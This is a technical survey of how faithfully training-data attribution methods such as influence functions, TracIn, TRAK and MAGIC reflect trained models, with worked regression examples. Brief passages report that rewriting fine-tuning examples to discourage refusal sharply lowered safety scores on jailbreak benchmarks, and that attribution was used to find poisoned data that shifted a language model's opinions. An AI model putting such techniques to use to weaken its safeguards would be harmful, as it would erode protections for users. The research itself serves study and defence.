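# Faithfulness of Training-Data Attribution: When an Explanation by Examples Matches a Trained Model

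## Trained models, training examples and the scores that link them

Training-data attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by pointing to the data the model learned from. Each method scores every training example for its importance to one output, such as the label a classifier assigned to a photograph. Developers use these scores to find mislabelled data and to trace errors back to the examples behind them. Earlier methods score parts of the input instead, such as the photograph's pixels. According to quanda's software documentation page *What is Training Data Attribution?*, critics often found these input scores unreliable and hard to understand, and researchers explored training-data attribution as one response. The statistician R. Dennis Cook and others studied the same underlying question in the 1970s and 1980s, when they examined how much a fitted regression depends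 on single observations.

An explanation of this kind is useful only if it agrees with the model it explains. Researchers call this agreement faithfulness, but they use the word to mean different things. Distinguishing these meanings requires a few definitions, all of which work on a model with a single parameter.

### A model with three training examples

A model is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x into an output. The parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts. A training example z = (x, y) pairs an input with a desired output y, and the loss L(z, θ) measures how far the model misses it. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the training objective, the sum of the losses on all n examples:

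J(θ) = L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)

The gradient ∇J lists the slope of the objective J with respect to each parameter, and at a minimum every slope is zero. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of J, and it measures curvature, or how quickly the slopes change as the parameters change. With one parameter, the gradient and the Hessian are both single numbers.

As an example, we can fit the line y = θx by least squares to the points A (1, 1), B (2, 2) and C (1, 3). The loss on a point is ½(θx − y)², its gradient is x(θx − y) and its second derivative is x². Summed over the points, the gradient is ∇J = 6θ − 8 and the second derivative is H = 6. The gradient is zero at θ̂ = 4/3, so the model predicts 4/3 at x = 1. A and B lie below the fitted line and pull it down, while C lies above and pulls it up.

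### Scores, and the examples a user sees

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that takes an example of interest and a training set and returns a vector of real-valued scores, one per training example. Each score refers to a chosen output, which may be a prediction, a classifier's raw score for a class, or the loss on a test example.

Few people would read a vector of fifty thousand scores, so an example-based explanation shows only a handful of training examples, usually the k with the highest scores. For example, HD-Explain, a method for image classifiers from *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu, 2024), computes a similarity between the test image and every training image, then retrieves the top k. This selection discards information. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the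 displayed examples unchanged but makes any numerical prediction based on the scores ten times too large. The ranking rule also matters, because an example with a large negative score comes first when ranked by absolute value and last when ranked by signed value. Anyone who claims that an explanation is faithful therefore has to specify whether they mean the full vector or the selected examples.

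### The influence function

The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in an output when the model is retrained without it. Measuring that effect for all n examples takes n further training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions, a shortcut from robust statistics that needs only the finished model, to modern machine learning.

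The derivation starts by giving example zᵢ an extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(zᵢ, θ). Write θ(ε) for the minimiser. Setting ε = 0 gives back θ̂, and ε = −1 deletes the example. At the minimiser the gradient vanishes:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) = 0

Now let Δ = θ(ε) − θ̂ and expand around θ̂. The first term becomes approximately HΔ, because ∇J(θ̂) = 0. The second becomes ε∇L(zᵢ, θ̂) plus a correction of order εΔ, which the derivation drops as too small to matter when ε is tiny. What remains is HΔ ≈ −ε∇L(zᵢ, θ̂). Solving for Δ and putting ε = −1 gives the estimated shift in the parameters after removal, H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ̂), and the chain rule turns it into a shift in the output:

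change in f(x) when zᵢ is removed ≈ ∇f(x; θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂)

In the three-point example, ∇f at x = 1 is 1 and H⁻¹ is 1/6, so each score is the point's gradient divided by 6.

| Training example | Gradient of its loss at θ̂ = 4/3 | Second derivative | Predicted change at x = 1 if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 1/3 | 1 | +0.056 |
| B (2, 2) | 4/3 | 4 | +0.222 |
| C (1, 3) | −5/3 | 1 | −0.278 |

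The formula assumes that θ̂ is a minimum, that the objective has second derivatives there, and that H is invertible. It also extends a calculation for infinitesimal ε to a full unit of weight, and in all three cases refitting on two points moves the line further than the table predicts.

Signs and scales vary between papers. Koh and Liang average the losses instead of summing them, so their Hessian for the three points would be 2 and removing a point would correspond to ε = −1/3, but the predicted change is the same. They also report the effect of adding weight to an example, so their formula has a minus sign in front, whereas Park and colleagues write it without one. In the table, a positive number means that removing the example raises the prediction.

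The inverse Hessian makes an example's influence depend on the rest of the training set. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other points to a removal. In directions where the objective is nearly flat, the parameters can move far before the other losses rise, so an example that pushes in such a direction has a large influence. They tested the effect of H⁻¹ on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful and every image with the other label appeared harmful. The full formula gave many images with the same label harmful scores.

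### Gradient products and kernel sums

TracIn, the method of Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoids the Hessian by following the training process. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, updates the parameters in small steps. In the simplest version each step uses one example z and moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the step size. To first order, that step reduces the loss on a test example z′ by

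η ∇L(z′, θ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ)

The inner product of the two gradients is the gradient-product score. TracIn adds up these terms over all the steps that used z. Garima and colleagues call an example with a positive total a proponent, since it lowered the test loss, and one with a negative total an opponent. Replaying every step of a long training run is impractical, so in practice they sum over a few saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that many users keep only the last checkpoint. The same paper also mentions the known problem that outliers have very large gradients, so the product overstates their influence. A common remedy is to divide the product by the lengths of the gradients.

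Suppose the test example is (1, 2). The fitted line predicts 4/3, so the gradient of the test loss is −2/3. Multiplying this by the gradients of A, B and C gives −0.22, −0.89 and +1.11. C is the proponent because training on it raises the line's prediction towards 2. A step of size 0.1 on C moves θ from 4/3 to 3/2 and lowers the test loss by 0.097, compared with a first-order estimate of 0.111.

Influence scores and gradient products rank the training examples identically when the model has a single parameter, because they differ only by the constant factor H. With many parameters, the Hessian stretches some directions and shrinks others, so the two rankings can differ.

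A kernel-weighted sum writes the output itself as a total over training examples:

f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x)

The kernel K measures the similarity between a training input and the test input. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) calls the weight αᵢ the global importance of an example, because it is the same for every test input, and K(xᵢ, x) its local importance. The example's score is the product of the two. For the fitted line, the kernel is K(xᵢ, x) = xᵢx and the weights are αᵢ = yᵢ/6, so the contributions at x = 1 are 1/6, 4/6 and 3/6, which add up to 4/3. Representer theorems provide such weights for whole classes of models.

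### Constants that limit how fast things change

Guarantees about attribution scores rest on limits to how quickly the loss, its gradient and its Hessian can vary. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) collects the usual definitions. A function g is Lipschitz with constant G if

|g(u) − g(v)| ≤ G‖u − v‖ for all u and v,

where ‖u − v‖ is the distance between the two points. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest such G, in other words the largest ratio of change in the output to change in the input. The prediction at x = 2 is 2θ, so moving θ by 0.1 moves the prediction by 0.2 and the constant is 2. Here the "input" of the function is θ. The same prediction also has a Lipschitz constant in x, which is 4/3, and a bound on one implies nothing about the other. Some functions have no finite constant at all: the loss on C has slope θ − 3, which grows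 without limit, although between θ = 1 and θ = 2 it never exceeds 2 in size.

A loss is smooth with constant β if its gradient meets the same condition, changing by at most β times the distance moved. The loss on B has gradient 4θ − 4, so its β is 4. Smoothness also limits the error of a first-order approximation to (β/2)‖u − v‖². The test loss has β = 1 and the gradient step on C above had length 1/6, so the limit is 0.014, which is exactly the gap between 0.111 and 0.097.

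A loss has a Lipschitz Hessian with constant ρ if its matrix of second derivatives changes by at most ρ times the distance the parameters move. The size of that change is the most that the difference between the two matrices can stretch a vector of length one. *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients* (2018) states this condition alongside smoothness, the corresponding condition on the gradient. The least-squares loss for fitting a line has constant second derivatives, so ρ = 0. The function θ³ has second derivative 6θ, so ρ = 6.

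The conditions so far are upper limits. Strong convexity is a lower one: the training objective curves upwards by at least μ > 0 in every direction, so that

J(u) ≥ J(v) + ∇J(v)ᵀ(u − v) + (μ/2)‖u − v‖².

The three-point objective has μ = 6. The objective 3a², taken over two parameters a and b, has curvature 6 along a and none along b, so μ = 0. Every point on the line a = 0 is a minimum, and the Hessian has no inverse.

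Neural networks routinely have this problem. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that large networks have many optima and that training usually stops at parameters that are not an optimum, so the Hessian is singular or has negative curvature in some directions. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a positive number λ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian before it is inverted. With λ = 0.1, the curvatures 6 and 0 become 6.1 and 0.1, and their inverses are 0.16 and 10. The Hessian in the three-point example needs no damping, and λ = 6 would halve every score, reducing B's from 0.222 to 0.111. Damping guarantees positive curvature only if λ exceeds the size of the most negative curvature. Many implementations therefore also replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that has no negative curvature as long as the loss is convex in the model's outputs.

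### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on grounds the model never used.

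Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not include human judgement of an explanation's quality. People who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who do not understand it can only report whether the explanation looks right. Improved user performance is not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with this system, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

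Explanations by training examples can cause the same confusion, because people easily accept an example that looks similar. Garima and colleagues reported that the proponents TracIn found for handwritten digits resembled the test images, which is a finding about plausibility. By contrast, Koh and Liang found that some of the training images that most helped a neural network correctly classify one photograph of a fish were pictures of dogs. A viewer might well reject a dog as an explanation, but that reaction is not evidence about the network. In the three-point example, A is the training point that most resembles the prediction (1, 4/3), but it has the smallest influence score of the three.

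Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on a few tacit assumptions. One is that two models use the same reasoning if and only if they make the same predictions, so a method is unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. That standard fits training-data attribution badly. If we move the labels of A, B and C onto the fitted line, to 4/3, 8/3 and 4/3, and keep their inputs the same, the fit is again θ̂ = 4/3, so the two models agree on every input. But every gradient is now zero, and so is every influence score. These zeros are correct, because deleting any one of the moved points doesn't change the line. Attributions can be right about both models and still differ, because they describe how a model depends on its data as well as what it computes.

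Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful, since every explanation simplifies and some counterexample will always be found. They recommend assessing degrees of faithfulness instead, but the choice of scale remains open. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that any two of three established measures for scores on input features can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that "faithfulness" refers to a common relation between explanation and model that the general requirement only partly specifies.

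Researchers define faithfulness in training-data attribution in at least four ways. Under retraining accuracy, the view of Park and colleagues, scores are faithful if they correctly predict how outputs change when someone retrains the model on altered data. Under local sensitivity, which *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) helped make precise, they are faithful if they correctly measure how the finished model responds to a small reweighting of its training examples. Under output reconstruction, a weighted sum over training examples must recover the model's output, as in the kernel sums of Tsai and colleagues. Under parameter stability, scores must change only a little when the parameters change a little. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) require the same of scores on input features and call it reliability.

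## Faithfulness as predicting the effect of retraining

On this view, an attribution score predicts how much the model's output would have differed if the model had been trained without a given example. Retraining the model without that example shows whether the prediction is correct, so nobody has to judge whether the example looks like a sensible explanation.

Park and colleagues, who hold this view, used retraining to show that finding text that supports a statement is a different task from finding the text that led a model to produce it. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on short abstracts and then looked for the abstracts that had taught it particular facts. BM25, a standard keyword search method, was much better than their own method, TRAK, at finding abstracts that state a fact (0.77 against 0.42 on the benchmark's retrieval score). But when they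 removed the abstracts each method had picked and fine-tuned again, accuracy on those facts fell by 34% for TRAK's picks and only 10% for BM25's. Removing the abstracts that the benchmark lists as the source of each fact lowered accuracy by just 12%. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may combine facts from several abstracts or learn from sentence patterns.

### Retraining the three-point model

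For the line fitted to A, B and C, retraining takes a single division. The slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², so leaving out a point removes its terms from both sums.

| Point removed | New prediction at x = 1 | Leave-one-out effect | Influence-function estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 7/5 | +0.067 | +0.056 |
| B (2, 2) | 4/2 | +0.667 | +0.222 |
| C (1, 3) | 5/5 | −0.333 | −0.278 |

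B has the largest effect, twice the size of C's, but the influence function ranks C first. It gets all three signs right. Its estimates for A and C are about a sixth too small, and its estimate for B is only a third of the true effect.

The error comes from the correction of order εΔ that the derivation dropped. For least squares the correction is εxᵢ²Δ, and keeping it with ε = −1 gives the exact shift:

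Δ = ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂) / (H − xᵢ²)

The denominator is now the curvature of the remaining points, which is 5 after removing A or C and 2 after removing B. B supplies four of the six units of curvature, so the line is much easier to move without it. The influence function instead divides by 6 in every case.

Daryl Pregibon published a similar correction for logistic regression in 1981. TRAK builds on his formula but leaves out the correction, because Park and colleagues found that it had little effect on their scores. That is plausible for a training set of fifty thousand images, where no single image is likely to account for two-thirds of the curvature.

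### Scoring predictions over many subsets

Removing one example from a large training set usually changes a network very little, so most tests remove many at once. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) defines the task in a way that covers both cases. Each training example has a weight, which is 1 if the example is included and 0 if it is left out, and f(w) is the output of the model trained with weights w. A predictive data attribution is an explicit function f̂ that is fast to compute and satisfies f̂(w) ≈ f(w). The leave-one-out effect is the change in f when one weight drops from 1 to 0.

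Most attribution methods provide such a function by predicting the result for a subset as the sum of its examples' scores. The linear datamodeling score measures how closely the ranking of subsets by these sums matches their ranking by the results of actual retraining. Park and colleagues computed it as follows.

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training set, each half its size.
2. Train five models on each subset and average their outputs on a test example, which reduces the effect of the random seed.
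3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples it contains.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the averaged outputs and the sums. It is 1 if they put the subsets in the same order, and −1 if the orders are opposite.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2,000 test examples, using the same 500 models, and average the correlations.

The three-point example has three subsets of size two. Each score must now measure what an example adds when present, so the influence estimates change sign and become −0.056 for A, −0.222 for B and +0.278 for C. The last column instead shows sums of the kernel contributions 1/6, 4/6 and 3/6.

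| Training subset | Prediction after retraining | Sum of influence scores | Sum of kernel contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2.0 | +0.222 | 0.667 |
| B and C | 1.4 | +0.056 | 1.167 |
| A and B | 1.0 | −0.278 | 0.833 |

The influence scores rank the subsets correctly, so their linear datamodeling score is 1. The kernel contributions have a score of −0.5, even though they add up exactly to the original model's output.

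The influence scores get this perfect result even though they understate B's effect threefold and rank C above B by size. The linear datamodeling score misses both errors because it is a rank correlation, which ignores scale, and because it tests sums of scores rather than individual scores. A user shown only the example with the largest absolute score would see C, and the linear datamodeling score would not indicate that B matters more.

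Adding exact individual effects can also predict the wrong direction for a group. The leave-one-out effects of B and C add up to +0.333, but removing both leaves only A, and the prediction falls by 0.333. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that the linear datamodeling score assesses additive scores, and that summing can discard the joint effects of examples. Near-duplicates are a common cause. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) describe a classifier with two neighbouring training points. Removing either one has little effect on the decision boundary, but removing both changes it completely.

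### TRAK and the cost of training noise

Before TRAK, the most accurate approach was to learn the scores from retraining. Datamodels, the method behind the linear datamodeling score, trains networks on many random subsets of the training data and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were included. Park and colleagues used up to 300,000 networks for this baseline on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

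TRAK needs far fewer trained networks than datamodels do. It treats a network as linear in its parameters near their final values, which turns classification into a logistic regression with gradients as inputs. It then compresses the gradients with a random projection, applies the simplified Pregibon formula and averages the results over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data. On tasks with many classes, a last step sets small scores to zero. Park and colleagues reported accuracy comparable to datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation, on average.

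On CIFAR-10, TRAK with 100 networks reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.355. Its scores for individual images had a rank correlation of 0.26 with datamodel scores, compared with 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn.

A score of 0.355 is still low, but the method is only partly to blame. Even the average of five retrained models contains some noise from the random seed, and no attribution method can predict that noise from the data. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much this lowers the result:

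measured correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of models per subset, and λ is the variance in the output due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For CIFAR-10, λ was an estimated 3.43, so the seed affected the output more than the choice of subset did. λ was 0.19 for BERT, a language model, on a question-answering task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

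With λ = 3.43, a perfect attribution method would score about 0.77 with five models per subset and 0.48 with one. If Park and colleagues' networks were equally noisy, TRAK's 0.355 would correspond to roughly 0.46 without noise. The formula strictly applies only to Pearson correlation, but the two kinds of correlation differed by about 0.02 at most in Vary and colleagues' tests. Without this correction, scores from different datasets or with different numbers of models per subset are not comparable.

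The correction also saves computation. Two models per subset are enough to estimate the noise, and Vary and colleagues used these to reproduce the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer retrainings. A second correction removes the bias from using few subsets, and with it 32 subsets gave the same accuracy as 96 subsets.

### What MAGIC holds fixed

Ilyas and Engstrom removed the seed noise from the question altogether. They split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

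E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + Var[f(w)]

The first part of the error depends on the attribution method. The second is the variance between training runs on the same data, which is the same for every method. It is zero if the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice stay fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom call this setting single-model attribution, because the goal is to predict how one particular model would have turned out with different data, rather than how a newly trained model would turn out on average, as in the usual test.

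MAGIC treats the whole training run as a single function of the example weights and differentiates through it. It starts from the test output, works backwards through the training steps, and adds up how much each example's weight contributed at each step. This gives the exact derivative of the output with respect to every example weight, without assuming that training ended at a minimum.

MAGIC scored far higher than the existing methods it was compared with, TRAK and EK-FAC. EK-FAC approximates the inverse Hessian in a way that is practical for large networks. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, while the existing methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than random guessing.

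The 0.96 is not directly comparable with TRAK's earlier 0.355, because Park and colleagues removed half the data and averaged over seeds, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% and kept the seed fixed. MAGIC's accuracy also declined as they removed more data, up to 20%. The derivative is exact, but using it to predict the effect of a deletion still means extrapolating linearly from the full dataset. In the three-point example, the exact derivative is the influence function, which gives +0.222 for a deletion that actually changes the prediction by +0.667.

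*Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, reports a rerun of the GPT-2 experiment with 50 test items and 400 retrainings. The linear datamodeling scores for MAGIC and EK-FAC were comparable to those in the original papers.

MAGIC has two practical limits. Each test example needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Explaining 2,000 test images would take as much compute as 6,000 to 10,000 training runs. Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the weights. Many standard training routines don't, so users may have to modify them. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data from those steps.

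### Deleting influential examples from language models

The test itself also requires too much compute as models grow. *LoRIF* (2026) trained GPT-2-small from scratch 500 times, using 100 subsets with five models each. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) avoided some of this training by reusing 100 subsets and retraining losses that an earlier project had released. For the largest models, *LoRIF* proposes the tail-patch score, which gives the finished model a little more training on the retrieved examples and measures the effect on the target output. This score rose and fell with the linear datamodeling score for every method tested except one based on the similarity of internal representations. However, it is only indirect evidence about training without an example, because it measures what happens when a finished model is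 trained on that example again.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, ran a direct test on four open-weight language models with one to seven billion parameters. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC influence scores to rank the fine-tuning examples by their predicted effect on the likelihood of 300 abstaining answers. Then they took 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking, deleted it or doubled its weight, and retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order.

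Deleting the supposedly helpful examples should have made abstention rarer, and doubling their weight should have made it more common. Neither happened reliably. The effects were unstable during training, were not consistently larger than those of the same changes to random examples, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Across other weights, the size of the effect had no consistent relation to the size of the change.

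Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B, and the predictions were weak on two benchmarks. On both, higher scores mean safer behaviour.

| Change to the fine-tuning data | WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Delete supposedly helpful examples | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Delete supposedly harmful examples | 0.784 | 0.825 |
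| Delete random examples | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite helpful examples to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Rewrite random examples to discourage refusal | 0.346 | 0.631 |

Deleting the top-ranked examples had the same effect as deleting the bottom-ranked ones on both benchmarks, and deleting random examples lowered safety more. Rewriting the responses while keeping the instructions had a much larger effect. In the abstention experiments, rewriting also worked better on influential examples than on random ones, but the table shows that this advantage nearly vanished on one of the two safety benchmarks.

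Luo and colleagues note that rewriting an example does not test what influence scores predict, since it replaces the example's gradient with a different one. They found that influence scores can locate examples that are useful to edit. The scores still fail when judged by retraining accuracy, because they are meant to predict the effect of reweighting and did not.

The experiment doesn't show where the failure arises. The influence scores predicted the likelihood of sample answers, but the benchmarks counted how often models abstained or refused on other questions. Removing 2.5% of the data from one end of a ranking is also a larger and less random change than the 1% deletions whose effects MAGIC predicted well. But the result agrees with Ilyas and Engstrom's finding that EK-FAC did no better than chance on Gemma-2B, even for random deletions and for the loss itself.

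### Whether leave-one-out effects survive a change of seed

All these tests assume that retraining gives a definite result to compare the scores with. K and Søgaard argue that for neural networks it often doesn't. They trained small image classifiers on about a thousand handwritten characters, 0s and 1s in one dataset and As and Bs in another. For each of 200 test images, they measured the leave-one-out effect of every training image by retraining without it from the same initial parameters. They repeated the measurement with different initial parameters and compared the two sets of results.

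Leave-one-out effects were almost uncorrelated between runs. With two different initialisations, their rank correlation was 0.037 for the digits and 0.004 for the letters. When only the order of the training data changed, it was 0.046 and 0.005. The most influential tenth of the digits in one run shared 19% of its members with the most influential tenth in another, compared with 10% expected by chance. Influence functions were just as unstable, but TracIn with checkpoints had a rank correlation of 0.83 between initialisations for the digits.

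In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. Existing methods gave one of these images a high influence when it came first and a much lower one when it came second.

K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out effects cannot serve as a gold standard for networks like these. They recommend averaging attribution scores over several training runs, and they judge methods by their ability to detect deliberately poisoned training data.

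Fixing the seed, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, answers only part of this objection. It makes the effect of a deletion well defined for one training run, and MAGIC can then predict that effect. But K and Søgaard also kept the initial parameters fixed within each comparison, and the effects they measured still did not carry over to other seeds. A single-model attribution can therefore be correct about one model and give almost no information about the next model trained on the same data. Such an attribution may be enough for someone investigating one deployed model, but someone deciding which examples to delete before the next training run needs scores that hold across seeds, which MAGIC can provide only by averaging over many runs.

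### Predicting a distribution of outputs

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, accept that training is random and change what an attribution should predict. Training on a dataset D produces a distribution of possible outputs, one for each combination of initial parameters and data order. The distributional influence of an example z is the difference between two such distributions:

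influence of z = Δ(outputs after training on D, outputs after training on D without z)

The user chooses the difference function Δ. It can be the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This choice can change how the training examples rank. In a small regression problem, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein distance shifted the mean only modestly but made the outputs vary much more from run to run. A different example had the largest effect on the mean.

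On this account, the usual linear datamodeling score tests only predictions of the mean, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions that test predictions of other properties of the distribution. In a test on handwritten digits, influence functions correctly identified training images whose removal would reduce the variance of the output.

Earlier work reported that methods such as influence functions cannot accurately predict the result of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", and the same argument applies to K and Søgaard's results. Suppose the seed changes an output with a standard deviation of 1, and removing an example shifts the average output by 0.01. Showing that shift at two standard errors would take about 80,000 training runs with the example and 80,000 without it. The difference between two single runs would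 be almost entirely noise, so we would expect a correlation near zero between seeds even if every example had a real and predictable average effect. K and Søgaard compared only four seeds, too few to rule this out. By this argument, leave-one-out effects remain valid as a definition, but testing them one example at a time often requires too many training runs to be practical.

Panda and colleagues agree that influence should be described by a distribution, but they want a single number that measures the size of an effect relative to the noise. They point out that averages can hide information that matters for a decision. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and does nothing in the rest. The average gain is the same, but someone who will retrain once should remove the first example, while someone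 who will retrain many times and keep the best model should remove the second.

Panda and colleagues define influence with a hypothesis test. An observer sees a result from training, such as the loss on a test example, and has to decide whether the training data included a given set of examples. The easier this is to decide, the more influential the set is. They measure this with a number μ, where telling the two cases apart is as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, when both have variance 1. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss the removal 74% of the time at μ = 1 and 9% of the time at μ = 3. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect.

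Two distributions can differ in many ways, so reducing the comparison to one number needs a justification. Panda and colleagues justify it by adapting a result from the theory of data privacy. If training consists of many nearly identical random steps, the combined test approaches the normal case, for much the same reason that sums of many random variables do.

Estimating μ from its definition would take hundreds of training runs with the examples and hundreds without. f-INE instead collects its data within a single run. At each step it computes the gradient product between the test example and a random batch, once with the examples in question and once without, and measures how easily the two sets of values can be told apart. Panda and colleagues report that f-INE selected influential examples more consistently across seeds than influence functions, TRAK or TracIn did. They also used it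 on Llama-3.1-8B to find poisoned training examples that had shifted the model's opinions.

The weak point is the move from the definition to the algorithm. Successive training steps are not independent, although f-INE works with differences between them to reduce the dependence. Each gradient product also describes one step of a run that included the examples, whereas the definition compares complete runs with and without them. Consistency across seeds shows that the estimate is repeatable, but only retraining can show whether it predicts the effect of removing the examples.

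## Faithfulness as measuring the finished model's sensitivity

Someone who downloads an open-weight model receives a single set of parameters. They may have no training code or checkpoints, and even with both they may not be able to afford another training run. Retraining would also produce a different model from the one they want to understand, and a leave-one-out effect measured in one run can disappear in the next. The sensitivity view instead considers a score faithful if it correctly measures how the finished model responds when the weight of a training example changes slightly.

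Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, base their case for this standard on what the user can access. A user who can rerun the training algorithm can retrain on altered data and get scores that describe the algorithm. A user with checkpoints can trace each example's effect along the training path, as TracIn does. A user with only the final model can do neither, so Wei and colleagues propose that attribution should measure the model's sensitivity.

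Defining how a model "responds" takes some work. When we reweight a point in the three-point regression, the line moves to the new minimum of the loss. A neural network's loss rarely has a unique minimum, and training rarely reaches one, so researchers have to specify where the parameters should go.

### The proximal Bregman response function

One definition of faithfulness came from an attempt to explain why influence functions seemed to fail. By 2022, several groups had found that influence estimates agree with leave-one-out retraining for logistic regression but often not for neural networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Juhan Bae and colleagues argued that the estimates accurately measure something other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining.

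The three-point example shows the problem if we stop fitting early, at a slope of 1.2 instead of 4/3. Resuming training without A raises the slope by 0.2, to 1.4. But resuming with A still in the data would have raised it by 0.133 anyway, so two-thirds of the change comes from the extra training rather than from removing A.

Bae and colleagues remove this effect by replacing the training objective with one that the stopped model already minimises. Write θˢ for the stopped parameters. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters θ that minimise

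D₁ + … + Dₙ − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here ε is the weight removed from the example z. At ε = 0, the parameters stay at θˢ. If the training objective is a sum of losses, ε = 1 deletes z.

Each Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from the stopped model's prediction. If ℓᵢ(u) is the loss on that example when the output is u, and uˢ is the stopped model's output, then

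Dᵢ = ℓᵢ(u) − ℓᵢ(uˢ) − ℓᵢ′(uˢ)(u − uˢ)

This is the gap between the loss and its tangent line at uˢ. The gap is zero at u = uˢ and, if the loss is convex in the output, never negative. For squared error it equals ½(u − uˢ)², which has the model's own earlier prediction in place of the true label. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the model's predicted probabilities likewise replace the labels.

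The middle term, −εL(z, θ), represents the deletion of z by cancelling some of the pressure to fit it. The last term penalises distance from θˢ in parameter space, and λ is the damping. Together, the three terms describe the effect of removing one example while keeping the model's other predictions and its parameters close to what they were.

For the line stopped at 1.2, with no damping, deleting A under the PBRF gives a slope of 1.24. The influence function at the same point gives 1.233, which is close because it is the first-order approximation to the PBRF. At θˢ, the second derivative of the summed divergences is exactly the Gauss-Newton Hessian, because the terms containing the network's own curvature are multiplied by a factor that is zero when the predictions have not changed. *Steering by Influence* therefore describes the damped Gauss-Newton score as the exact influence on a different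 object. The score is exact only for an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, not for a full deletion.

### Where the gap to retraining comes from

Bae and colleagues divide the gap between leave-one-out retraining and influence estimates into five parts. Each part comes from comparing two models that differ in one respect.

1. The warm-start gap separates retraining from the original initial parameters from continuing at θˢ. It vanishes if the objective has a single minimum that both runs reach.
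2. The proximity gap is the effect of adding the penalty on parameter distance.
3. The non-convergence gap is the effect of replacing the training loss with the Bregman divergences.
4. The linearisation error separates the PBRF from its first-order approximation.
5. The solver error separates that approximation from the result of an iterative method, which large models need because nobody can invert their Hessians directly.

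For the stopped line and point A, the third part is the change from 1.4 to 1.24, and the fourth is the change from 1.24 to 1.233. The other three parts are zero.

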